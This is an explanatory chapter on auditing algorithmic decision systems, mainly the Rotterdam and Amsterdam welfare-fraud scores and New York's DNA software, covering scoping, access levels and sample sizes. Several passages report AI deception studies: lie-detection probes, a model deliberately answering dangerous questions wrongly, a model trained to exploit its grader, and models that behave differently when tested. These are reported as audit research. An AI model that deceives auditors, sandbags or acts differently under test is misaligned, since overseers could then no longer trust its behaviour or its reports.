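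The most serious warning sign is that the values which decide the outcome are missing. A large repository can hide this, because hundreds of thousands of lines of code can look like full disclosure. Bekavac and Mayer's method of working backwards is a good way to check. For a fraud score, the reader would start with the letter notifying a family that it is under investigation, then look for the threshold that triggered it, the weights behind the score, and the source of each input. If the reader can trace the decision no further than the threshold, the published code does not show how the city chooses whom to investigate.

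## Deciding what the auditor may see and test

Fingerprints and signed statements can show which system produced a decision, but judging whether the decision was good requires an audit. "Is the fraud score fair?" is too vague for an auditor to test, so the city and the auditor first have to agree on a question that evidence can answer. They can then work out what access, data, computing power and time the auditor needs.

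### From a worry to a question

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) describes an audit as checking evidence against a specific claim, within a stated scope (the components that the audit includes) and by stated criteria. Suppose a councillor worries that the fraud score is unfair to single parents. A testable version would be: "In 2025, among claimants who had done nothing wrong, did the score flag single parents more than 1.25 times as often as couples?" This specifies the period, the groups, the kind of error and the limit. If the city doesn't specify the kind of error, it can end up in a dispute like the one between ProPublica and the makers of COMPAS, who each used a definition of fairness that supported their side.

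The wording also determines what data the auditor needs. The city knows the truth only about people it investigated. It never investigated most claimants with low scores, so it doesn't know how many of them had done nothing wrong. To answer the councillor's question, the auditor needs investigation results for a random sample of claimants, whatever their scores. An office that already picks some investigations by lottery has such a sample. Without one, the auditor could use existing records to compare how often investigations of flagged single parents and flagged couples found nothing. That comparison answers a different question, and the auditor should say so in the report.

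The scope should also specify who has to prove what. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor starts from an assumption and checks whether the evidence is strong enough to reject it. They compare this assumption to a legal presumption, because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to overturn it. Suppose the auditor estimates a ratio of 1.4, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 1.8. That range includes the limit of 1.25, so the evidence is too weak to overturn a presumption either way. The system would pass if it were presumed to be within the limit and fail if it were presumed to exceed it, so the parties should settle the presumption before anyone sees the results.

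Here is how three worries might turn into lists of resources. The times are only illustrative.

| Worry | Audit question | Access | Data | Computing power and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fraud score picks on single parents | Did it flag innocent single parents more than 1.25 times as often as innocent couples? | Past scores and thresholds | A year of case records, with results for a random sample | A laptop and a few weeks |
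| The city reports flattering scores to the auditor | Do the reported scores match what the model produces from the same files? | The model's weights | Files that the auditor picks | A laptop and a few days |
| A chat assistant lies to its users | How often does it say something false that it otherwise gets right? | The model's internal states | Replies labelled as honest or false, covering several kinds of lie | Specialised chips and a few months |

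### Is black-box access enough?

Companies usually prefer to give auditors only black-box access. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that this is not enough for a rigorous audit. A system has too many possible inputs to try them all, so a black-box auditor has to guess which ones matter. Queries can reveal a failure, but no finite number of them can prove that there are no others. Auditors with black-box access also can't test a chat assistant's filters separately from its model. And a developer that knows which tests are coming can adjust the answers to those tests without fixing the underlying flaw.

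White-box access allows other kinds of tests. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chat assistant panders to users' political views. A black-box auditor can compare the answers it gives to self-described liberals and conservatives, but a few hundred comparisons may miss the cases where it panders. An auditor who can see the model's internal states can also check whether they represent the user's politics. If they don't, the model can't be adapting its answers to those politics. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for reading internal states are still imperfect. An auditor who can retrain the model can also find out whether it still has a dangerous ability that the developer tried to remove.

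Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have background information. Training data can show where a problem came from, and the developer's test results let the auditor focus on what the developer didn't test.

A professional black-box auditor disagreed with all of this in mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024). This auditor collects all the historical data available and looks at how the system treated real people, rather than guessing at inputs. On this view, an audit should establish whether something is going wrong, and finding the cause is an engineer's job. Someone who did both jobs would have a conflict of interest, because they could earn more by finding problems to fix.

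For a fraud score, mathbabe is mostly right. If a year of records shows that innocent single parents were flagged twice as often as innocent couples, that finding holds however the model produced its scores. But historical records give an auditor more than the query access that Casper and colleagues criticise, so the two positions are closer than they appear. Records can't show how a system would respond to situations that haven't arisen yet, and they often come from the organisation under audit, which may have altered them.

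Cen and Alur take a middle position. They regard black-box access as the minimum for any audit, partly because auditors can attribute what they find to the system itself and can use the same test on different models. But they accept that such access does not show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

### Measuring what access is worth

None of these authors measured how much better an audit gets with more access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) did so for three tasks in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*. They varied how much of the model the auditor could see, how many queries the auditor could make, and how much computing power the auditor had.

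For each task, the researchers trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job in place of a human. The lowest level of access gave the probe only the model's final answers. The next added the numerical scores or probabilities behind them, and further levels added the model's internal layers one at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output. The probe's size represented the auditor's computing power. The researchers ran every combination of resources 64 times, with different random starting points and data.

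#### Estimating a fairness gap

The first task was to estimate the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a model's predictions are positive for 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap is 0.15. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small models, each with five inputs, on invented data and gave them gaps of different sizes. They trained the probe on 1,155 of these models and tested it on 253 others. The probe's input was between 4 and 100 queries at a time, with the model's responses.

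More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe was reasonably large. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's answers, which the auditor can already see.

Computing power may have helped partly because the probe had to learn from examples how to estimate the gap between groups, whereas a human auditor could subtract one group's average from the other's on a pocket calculator. The result about queries is more likely to apply to a real audit. If a city offers an auditor studying error rates either the model's internal layers or another year of records, the auditor should usually take the records.

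#### Detecting substituted answers

In the second task, a dishonest developer receives a query about one person and returns the model's answer for a different person. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 small models for this task. They made the substitution hard to spot by choosing a similar person for whom the model gave the opposite answer with about the same confidence.

They measured success with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen manipulated response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. For example, if a detector gives two manipulated responses scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest ones 0.6 and 0.1, the manipulated response has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

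When the probe saw only the model's yes-or-no answers, AUROC stayed at about 0.50, which is chance level, regardless of the probe's size or number of queries, because a "yes" looks the same whichever person it belongs to. On average, access to the numerical score behind the answer added 0.08, the layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added another 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and a bigger probe rarely helped.

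This is a serious problem for an auditor who relies on answers the organisation supplies. However, the result depends on how carefully the developer chooses the substitute. When the researchers used a cruder method, the numerical score alone was enough to detect the cheating almost perfectly. They also assumed that the developer would hand over genuine internal values for the wrong person, and didn't test a developer who invented them. An auditor who has the weights of a small fraud score doesn't need a detector, because they can recalculate the score from the claimant's file and compare it with the one supplied.

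#### Detecting lies

The third task used four large language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B (the numbers are their sizes in billions of weights). Each model had answered simple questions, such as whether Bishkek is the name of a city, sometimes under instructions to deceive the user. A wrong answer under those instructions counted as a lie if the model otherwise got the question right. The probe's input included the question and the reply, but not the instructions.

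| What the probe could see | AUROC with 100 transcripts | AUROC with 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| The text of the reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Also the probability of each word | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Also one internal layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

These figures are averages over the four models, with the largest probe. A probe with access to one internal layer and 100 transcripts did better than one with 3,000 transcripts but no internal access. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, so an auditor may gain little by asking for the whole model instead of a single layer. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

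The averages hide differences between models. On Mistral, 3,000 transcripts without internal access gave 0.88, which beat the 0.85 from 100 transcripts with access to one layer. On Qwen, the larger set without internal access also gave 0.88, but the smaller set with one layer gave 0.98. A regulator that tested only one of these models could set the wrong access rule for the other.

Extracting the internal states for more than 20,000 replies from the four models took only 2.4 hours of processor time on high-end AI chips. An auditor could easily get that much computing power, but would need the developer's permission to extract the states.

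The probes did much worse on kinds of lie they hadn't seen in training. With the most data and full access, AUROC fell from 0.99 to an average of 0.67. In one new setting, a user asked a dangerous multiple-choice question and the model deliberately chose a wrong answer. Llama's probe scored 0.49 there and Mistral's 0.47, about the same as guessing. Extra training data often made the results on new lies slightly worse. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes partly learned to recognise the effect of being told to lie, which is absent when a model lies for another reason. An auditor who wants to use a lie detector should therefore ask for labelled examples of the kind of lie the audit is about.

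An auditor would need to interpret even a good lie detector's results carefully, because most of the replies it flags could be honest. Suppose it catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 10% of honest replies, and 1 reply in 100 is a lie. Out of 10,000 replies, it would flag 90 lies and 990 honest replies, so only about 8% of the flagged replies would be lies.

#### How far the results apply

Two of the three tasks used tiny models trained on invented data, and the third used a set of test questions rather than conversations with real users. The probes also learned from examples whose right answers the researchers already knew, including more than a thousand models with known fairness gaps, and an auditor wouldn't have that advantage. But a skilled person might do better than a probe with the same resources. So the exact numbers shouldn't go into a contract or a law. The results are more useful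 for showing that the best use of an auditor's bargaining power depends on the question. If a company refuses to open its model, extra data can sometimes make up for that, but not when the worry is that the company is substituting answers.

An experiment with human auditors also suggests that access matters. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three discovered the hidden objective. The fourth could only query the model and failed. Because only one team had such limited access, its failure could partly reflect skill or luck. The experiment also can't separate the value of the weights from that of the training data, because the successful teams had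 both. Another study that Goyal and colleagues cite found that lie detectors with access to a model's internals were only slightly better than those without it.

### Four levels of assurance

A reader of an audit report needs to know how much confidence the auditor's access justifies. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels for audits of the companies that build the most capable models.

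| Level | Length | What the auditor gets | What the audit can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a system, and some internal information | Differences between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals, decision records, incident reports and staff interviews | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
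| 3: high | Several years | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, and authority to examine anything | Deception that also compromises the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, the auditor mostly takes the company's word for how it works. A typical conclusion would be that the auditor found no evidence in three weeks of queries that a system could reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that the model it is examining is the one in use. Only levels 3 and 4 are designed to catch a company that is trying to deceive the auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 for all frontier AI and level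 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered level 3 very difficult at the time and level 4 infeasible.

They also argue that publishing information can't replace such audits. Many important details should stay confidential, and outsiders would need expertise to interpret them. A company that chooses what to publish can also soften or leave out bad results. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, so they stand to gain from more audits. But their argument about confidentiality is sound, and it applies equally to a city's welfare files.

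A city doesn't need a million-dollar audit of a small scoring model, and giving an auditor full access to one costs little. The audit's conclusions can still mislead. Brundage and colleagues describe how an auditor who is right about the system they examined can be wrong about the organisation, because it also runs riskier versions elsewhere. If forty cities use one supplier's score with different thresholds, a clean result in one city is weak evidence about the others. A conclusion can also become outdated when someone changes a setting, so the audit's scope should list the settings that the conclusion depends on.

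### Objections to access, and some answers

Companies object that auditors could leak trade secrets, expose personal data or let someone steal a model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, says in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that assessors should get "only the minimum information necessary", and that training data and weights need protection. It says assessors should show that they can keep information safe before a company gives them any. The Forum adds that assessors may be unable to fully repeat a company's tests if those tests depend on secret techniques or on infrastructure that the company can't safely share.

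These concerns are reasonable. Goyal and colleagues note that people have extracted training data and worked out some of a model's characteristics using only ordinary query access. The difficulty with the Forum's rule is deciding what is necessary. If the company decides alone, it can exclude evidence that would embarrass it, and the auditor may not know enough to object. There are three practical ways to give auditors more access without handing over everything.

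#### Secure rooms

The auditor can work on the company's computers at its premises and take nothing away. This is normal in other fields. Casper and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear sites. When one company considers buying another, a separate "clean team" often studies the confidential files and keeps them from anyone who could use them to compete. Auditors can also sign confidentiality agreements with penalties for leaks. Casper and colleagues point out that a company's own employees may be a bigger risk than auditors, because rivals regularly try to recruit them.

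A secure room has to protect the auditor as well. Brundage and colleagues say that the company shouldn't be able to watch or influence the tests, since it could prepare its system for them next time. That is hard to guarantee on the company's own computers. One solution is that the auditor brings a sealed machine, and the company checks that it contains only the agreed results before the auditor takes it away.

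#### Remote queries

The auditor can also query the data and receive only the answers. For example, an auditor could get the error rate among single parents without seeing any individual's file. OpenMined, a non-profit foundation, makes open-source software for this. With some systems of this kind, the auditor develops the tests on a mock model and invented data, then submits them to run on the real model and data. OpenMined's software has been tested in a trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute but, according to Brundage and colleagues, only on small systems that weren't in public use.

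Answers can still reveal private information. Suppose an auditor asks how many single parents in a district the score flagged and gets 41, then asks how many it flagged apart from those born on 3 May 1988 and gets 40. If only one single parent in the district has that birthday, the auditor learns that the score flagged that parent. The software can refuse questions about small groups, limit the number of questions or add a little random error to each answer. But these protections make it harder to study small minorities, who may be the people most at risk.

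Remote access to a model's internals has a similar problem. Casper and colleagues describe interfaces that let auditors run almost any white-box test without copying the weights, but someone could reconstruct the weights from some combinations of results. They suggest letting the company object to a particular request and having someone else decide whether to allow it.

#### Staged access

The auditor can begin with the least sensitive material and get more if the evidence justifies it. For a fraud score, the auditor might first see documents and past decisions, and get the model's weights only if some of the recorded scores look wrong. This works only if the parties agree in advance on what triggers the next stage. Otherwise they have to negotiate each request, and the company can stall until the auditor's time runs out. Lack of time can restrict an audit as much as lack of access. The outside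 researchers who investigated a breach of Hugging Face's systems by OpenAI's agents in 2026 had six days and couldn't query the main model involved.

The scope should also set out what happens if the organisation refuses access. Financial auditors can qualify their opinion, or decline to give one, when a client withholds evidence. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason. A company with nothing to hide then has a reason to cooperate.

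### A specimen scope for a welfare score

The scope below is for an invented city that wants an audit of its fraud score. The auditor gets the weights from the second stage onwards, because the model is small and recalculating scores is the surest way to detect any that were substituted. The auditor also picks cases from the payment records, which a different department keeps, so that the welfare office can't leave awkward cases out of the sample.

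| Item | Terms |
|---|---|
| System | Version 3 of the fraud score, its threshold, its data sources and the caseworkers' review, as used in 2025. The city supplies fingerprints of the code, weights and settings. |
| Question 1 | Among claimants who had done nothing wrong, did the score flag single parents more than 1.25 times as often as couples? |
| Question 2 | Do the recorded scores match those that the fingerprinted model produces from the same files? |
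| Question 3 | How often did caseworkers overrule the score for each group? |
| Burden of proof | For question 1, the city must show that the ratio is within the limit. If the evidence can't settle it, the report says "not shown". |
| Not covered | The security of the servers, which needs a separate security audit, and versions of the score used by other cities. |
| Data | All claims from 2025 with names removed, and the results of investigations that the city assigned by lottery. The auditor calculates before the start whether there are enough of these. |
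| Stage 1, weeks 1 to 4 | Documents, code, thresholds and past scores. The auditor can also submit invented cases to the score. |
| Stage 2, weeks 5 to 8 | Weights, training data and complete files for cases that the auditor picks from the payment records, all in a secure room. |
| Stage 3, weeks 9 to 12 | Change records and internal messages about the score. This stage starts automatically if any recorded score fails to match without an innocent explanation, or if the estimated ratio is above 1.25. |
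| Staff | Private interviews with six caseworkers whom the auditor selects, and with one of the supplier's engineers. |
| Computing power | One ordinary workstation with no internet connection, running the auditor's own software. |
| Confidentiality | No individual's file leaves the room, and neither do figures for groups of fewer than 10 people. The city and the supplier can't see the auditor's test cases. |
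| Delays | If the city delivers something late, the auditor gets the same number of extra days. |
| Disputes | A named arbitrator rules on any refused request within five working days. The report lists every refusal, and the auditor may draw adverse conclusions from it. |
| Changes | The auditor may add a question if the evidence points to a problem outside the first three. The city may not remove one. |
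| Statement of access | The report lists everything the auditor asked for, what arrived and when. |

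## Carrying out the audit

Once the city and the auditor agree on a scope, the auditor can begin. The order of the steps matters, because even a careful test is useless if the auditor runs it on the wrong version of the system. Each step has a typical failure that readers of the audit report can often spot.

| Step | Typical failure | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the criteria | Someone chooses the measure after seeing the results | The report relies on a measure that the scope never mentioned |
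| 2. Confirm the version | The auditor tests a version that nobody uses | The code changed after the last validation, or past decisions can't be reproduced |
| 3. Model the threats | The list covers outside hackers and nobody else | No finding concerns staff, suppliers or the data feeds |
| 4. Review code and dependencies | Reviewers check that the code runs, but not that it follows the published method | Nobody has compared the code with the documents |
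| 5. Rebuild and run | The auditor only reads | The report contains no outputs that the auditor produced |
| 6. Test behaviour | There are too few cases, or they don't resemble real ones | The report says "no difference found" without a margin of error |
| 7. Study how staff use the output | The auditor trusts the written procedure | Logs show officials approving flags within seconds |
| 8. Write up | The conclusion goes further than the tests | The report makes a general claim, such as "the system is fair" |

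### Criteria, version and threats

The city of Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, calculated several measures of fairness for the model's first version. In this table, a "sound" application is one that didn't need investigating.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
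| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of sound applications flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flagged applications that were sound | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and against Dutch applicants by the last. The size of the gap also depends on who is counted. Non-Dutch applicants were 1.3 times as likely to be wrongly flagged among all applicants, and 1.7 times as likely among those with sound applications. With a limit of 1.5, the model would pass on the first figure and fail on the second.

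Amsterdam chose as its measure the share of all applicants who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That is reasonable, but someone who had already seen the table could have picked whichever measure suited them. The auditor should write down the measure, the limit and the method of calculation before seeing any results, and can publish a cryptographic hash of the plan to prove that it didn't change.

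The auditor confirms the version by comparing fingerprints and rescoring a sample of past cases. Proving that a server is running that version requires the methods described earlier, such as remote attestation. Honest organisations can also fail this step. When Amsterdam reran parts of its analysis for Lighthouse Reports, it couldn't reproduce its original split between training and test data. The journalists saw no sign of falsified numbers, but without the original split nobody can confirm that the test cases were new to the model.

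A threat model is a list of what could go wrong, who could cause it and where. GitHub's Security Lab, which uses AI agents to look for flaws in open-source software, starts its audits of web applications with one. According to Help Net Security's *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* (2026), the agents list every component, every point where data can enter and every action a user can take. For most of these, they also record what the developers intended. A program may be designed to execute commands, and the function that does so is an exploitable vulnerability only if untrusted data can reach it.

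For a fraud score, the entry points include the claimant's form, the caseworker's notes, the feed from the tax office and the screen where someone sets the threshold. The people to consider include a claimant who games the rules, an official who alters answers, as in Colombia, and a supplier who updates the model without telling anyone. An organisation can also invite the public to attack its system, as Swiss Post has done with its e-voting software, and may learn of threats its auditor missed.

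### Code and dependencies

Reviewers then read the code alongside the list of threats and the documents that describe what the system is supposed to do. They also have to check the dependencies, the packages of other people's code that the program relies on. The NOVA scan of open-source projects found 1,280 flaws in such packages, and 4,141 places where an application's own code reached a flawed package. Help Net Security reports that, for 2,776 of those places, the scanner produced a working attack that started from the application.

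Many tools only check whether a flawed version of a package is present, so their long lists don't distinguish flaws an attacker could use from flaws in code that the program never calls. An auditor who hands over such a list leaves the auditee to work out which flaws are which, and that is the hardest part of the work.

### New York's Forensic Statistical Tool

Starting in 2011, New York City's crime lab used the Forensic Statistical Tool in about 1,350 cases to analyse samples that mixed several people's DNA. The tool calculated a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the DNA results would be if the suspect had contributed to the sample than if the suspect had not. A ratio above 1 counts against the suspect. In one gun case, the tool gave a ratio of 156 for one pistol and 66 million for another.

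A state commission had approved the tool based on the lab's validation study. Soon after the lab began using it, staff found a problem with its mathematics, took it offline and rewrote parts of the code. According to ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab’s Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence*, the lab then ran a "performance check" instead of another full validation, and didn't inform the commission. The evidence used in court therefore came from a version the commission had not approved.

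Defence lawyers asked for the source code for years, but the lab refused, saying it was proprietary. According to ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code*, Judge Valerie Caproni found the code relevant in *U.S. v. Johnson* in July 2016 and ordered the lab to hand it over. She barred the defence from discussing it in public, but lifted the restriction the following year at ProPublica's request.

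The defence's experts found a function that the lab had never disclosed. The tool compares DNA at 15 locations, called loci, and multiplies together the ratios from all of them. At each locus, the function adds up the frequencies of the observed variants in each of four reference populations. If the total reaches 97% in any population, the function drops that locus. Suppose the other 14 loci give a combined ratio of 50, and the dropped one would have given 0.1, in the suspect's favour. The full calculation gives 5, which the lab describes as "limited" support for the prosecution. Without that locus, the ratio is 50, or "moderate" support.

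The code showed that this could happen but not how often. To measure the frequency for *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues installed the published software twice, once with the function switched off. They ran both copies on the 439 mixtures with known contributors from the lab's validation study.

- The function dropped data from 104 of the 439 mixtures (23.7%).
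- In 1,245 comparisons with people who had contributed DNA, the verbal label changed 36 times.
- In 28,000 comparisons with people who had not contributed, a handful of results changed from excluding the person to implicating them, and a handful changed the other way.

Matthews and colleagues conclude that the function skewed results against innocent people. Their counts of verbal labels provide little support for that conclusion, since each version wrongly implicated someone in 23 of the 28,000 comparisons. The stronger criticism is that a hidden change could alter the evidence against an individual defendant, who had no way to find out. Matthews and colleagues found no sign that the lab had meant to disadvantage the defence. The lab maintained that the change didn't affect its method and still defends the tool.

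Reading the code was essential because the public descriptions of the method didn't mention the function. Measuring the function's effect required a working copy of the software and samples with known answers. The software was difficult to install. It could only be operated by hand through a browser, so the researchers had to write scripts to automate the comparisons. An auditor should allow time for installation and scripting.

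### How many cases are enough

Suppose an auditor suspects that a fraud score flags 25% of innocent single parents but only 20% of innocent couples. That is a ratio of 1.25, the limit in the specimen scope. The number of cases needed in each group to tell these rates apart is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75] / (0.25 − 0.20)²

n = 7.84 × 0.3475 / 0.0025 ≈ 1,090

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the score treats the groups equally, the audit will wrongly report a difference 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so if the gap is this large, the audit will detect it four times out of five. Larger gaps need far fewer cases. About 290 per group are enough to tell 20% from 30%.

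The 1,090 people in each group must all be innocent and come from random investigations. If 21% of a random sample had broken a rule, as in Rotterdam, the city would need about 1,380 random investigations in each group, or 2,760 in all, which is more than many cities carry out in a year. The auditor could combine several years if the model didn't change, or the parties could agree in advance to look only for larger gaps.

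An auditor can't clear the system with a small sample either. Suppose the score flagged exactly 20% of the sampled cases in each group. With 1,090 cases per group, the true ratio of the two flag rates could plausibly be anywhere from 0.85 to 1.18, so the city has shown that the ratio is within the limit. With 200 cases per group, the range is 0.68 to 1.48, so the answer under the specimen scope is "not shown".

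Some failures are so rare that the auditor may never see one. Suppose a chat assistant gives no dangerous medical advice in 3,000 tests. If its true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of this result would be 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives this upper limit approximately, but only when there are no failures. A single failure in 3,000 tests would raise the limit to about 1 in 630.

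If an assistant gets a million medical questions a day, a rate just under 1 in 1,000 would still mean nearly 1,000 dangerous answers daily. The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If the auditor wrote 30 questions and made 100 slight variations of each, the 3,000 tests may provide little more evidence than 30 would, which supports only the claim that the rate is below 1 in 10.

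### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of fraud, and on average the city selected about 1,000 with the highest scores for investigation. Lighthouse Reports, working with the magazine WIRED, spent nearly two years obtaining the materials to test the model. The city supplied the code, the list of 315 inputs and eventually the model. It refused to release the training data, citing privacy, but sent a web page with charts summarising the data. The page's source turned out to contain the records themselves, without names or postcodes.

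The code and documents were enough to raise serious concerns. About 20 of the inputs measured language skills, which can stand in for ethnicity, and others recorded caseworkers' opinions, including comments on people's appearance. The code also included a script for checking whether the model flagged some groups too often, but the city confirmed that it had never used the script.

Nobody could work out the effect of an input such as gender by reading the code, because the model consisted of 500 decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. The journalists therefore made two copies of the training records. They set everyone's gender to male in one and female in the other, leaving everything else unchanged. They scored both copies and compared how many people were among the riskiest 10%. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be flagged. In a similar test, people with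 poor Dutch were 2.22 times as likely to be flagged as people with good Dutch.

They also compared the real groups without altering anyone's record, which can give quite different results. Parents were over-represented among the riskiest 10% by a factor of almost 1.7. When only parenthood varied between paired copies of a record, the factor for parents of one child was 1.09. Most of the gap therefore came from characteristics that are more common among parents, such as a past relationship. An auditor needs the paired copies to find out whether the model uses a characteristic, and the direct comparison to find out what happens to the people who have it.

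Paired copies can also describe impossible people. A record that lists someone as a parent must also list at least one child. The journalists found more than 130 such links between inputs and had to change the linked inputs together. Some unlikely combinations remained, such as people over 60 with young children.

The training data were unrepresentative in two ways that nobody could have found by reading the code. Age was the most important input, and young people got higher scores, yet the data included only 52 people under 27. A representative sample of the same size would have had about 880. Also, about half the people in the data had broken a rule, compared with 21% of those the city had picked at random.

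The journalists never received the outcomes of the investigations. They could show that the model flagged women more often than otherwise identical men, but not whether it was wrong about women more often. They could not have answered the first question in the specimen scope. Rotterdam accepted the findings. It had already suspended the model in 2021, after the city's own tests found bias it couldn't remove.

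### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried hard to avoid this outcome. Smart Check used only 15 inputs and excluded gender, nationality and age. The city also chose a model that makes it relatively easy to see how each input affects the score. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

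Before launch, the city ran the model on recent applications, and investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city also measured the bias of its own caseworkers, which few organisations do. When the model proved biased against migrants, the city reweighted the past cases and retrained it to correct for this. The city then used the retrained model on nearly 1,600 new applications in a live pilot in 2023.

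| Who or what did the screening | Who was more likely to be wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch nationals and women |
| First model, before launch | Non-Dutch nationals and men |
| Corrected model, before launch | Dutch and non-Dutch nationals about equally |
| Corrected model, in the pilot | Dutch nationals and women |

In the pilot, women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The model also flagged more people than the caseworkers had, although the aim was to flag fewer, and it was no better at finding the applications that deserved attention. The city stopped the pilot in November 2023, after spending an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

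The city could have foreseen from its own documents that the system would flag too many people. More than half the cases in the training data deserved investigation, while caseworkers had been flagging only about 7% of people. A threshold that suited the training data was likely too low for ordinary applicants, and Lighthouse Reports thinks raising it would easily have solved this problem.

The change in the direction of the bias, however, appeared only in live use, and nobody has fully explained it. The people who applied in 2023 may have differed from earlier applicants, and chance may also have contributed. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women. If it actually treated them equally, a gap at least this large would still occur about one time in six. If both rates were twice as high, the gap would double too, and one at least that large would occur by chance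 only about one time in thirty. An audit report should therefore give the number of people behind each percentage. Stopping was still justified if the city had the burden of proving that the model was fair, since it couldn't do so.

The correction for nationality also widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. The city missed this because it hadn't tested for parenthood. An auditor should repeat every test after a correction, including those the system passed the first time.

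### How staff use the output, and the write-up

An accurate score can still lead to bad decisions if officials misread it or defer to it too readily. Vadlamani and colleagues call audits of how people use scores particularly challenging because no good benchmarks exist for them. The auditor can start with the logs, which show how often caseworkers overrule the score and how long they spend on each decision. If the written procedure requires a careful review but most approvals take ten seconds, caseworkers aren't doing that review.

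A small experiment gives better evidence of whether scores change caseworkers' decisions. The auditor gives two groups of caseworkers the same files, with low scores for one group and high scores for the other. If caseworkers investigate 30% of the files with low scores and 60% of those with high scores, the scores are changing their decisions. About 40 decisions per group would be enough to detect a difference that large. The auditor should use practice files so that invented scores don't harm any claimant.

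The auditor also needs to know what people would have decided without the system. According to Pulitzer Center, a caseworker in Amsterdam reviewed each application alongside the model during the pilot. But Lighthouse Reports writes that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. A city that plans a pilot should keep both the model and human screening running, even though it costs more.

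In the report, the auditor answers each question in the scope and gives the number of cases and the margin of error. The report should also list the tests that found nothing, because a reader who sees only a difference that arose by chance will be misled. If an auditor compares 20 pairs of groups at 5% significance and the system treats all of them equally, there is a 64% chance that at least one comparison will show a difference.

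Some objections fall outside any set of audit criteria. A council that represents Amsterdam's benefit recipients opposed Smart Check altogether, arguing that a model was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. More thorough testing wouldn't have answered that objection, and an auditor shouldn't present a passed audit as an answer to it.

### Passing a test without deserving to

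An auditee that knows the tests can prepare for them. Vadlamani and colleagues mention two examples from outside AI. In the 1990s the company Pendragon accused Sun Microsystems of engineering its software to do well on Pendragon's speed test, CaffeineMark. Volkswagen later sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. A chat assistant's developer could similarly train the model on published test questions or route an auditor's account to a more cautious version.

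An audit can make a system look better than it is, even when nobody intends it to. Amsterdam chose its correction after seeing which groups the first model had treated badly, so a good result on the same applications was weaker evidence than a good result on new ones would have been. Some language models can also detect when they are being tested and may then behave differently.

The best protection against tuning is a set of tests that the auditee has never seen. The auditor can also run the well-known tests and compare the results. If a chat assistant gives safe answers to 98% of 500 published questions but to only 90% of 500 new ones of similar difficulty, chance can't plausibly explain the gap, and the developer has probably tuned the model to the published set.

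The auditor should test through the same channels as ordinary users, from accounts the company can't identify, to guard against being given a special version of the system. This isn't possible with a fraud score, since the auditor can't file false claims, but the auditor can recalculate past decisions with the fingerprinted model. Doing so also exposes the substituted answers that Goyal and colleagues studied. The auditor can also compare the audit sample with live records. If the score flags 8% of the sample but flagged 12% of all claimants last month, the city has to explain the difference. Repeating some tests unannounced months later makes it harder for the company to behave well only during the audit.

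### AI tools as code reviewers

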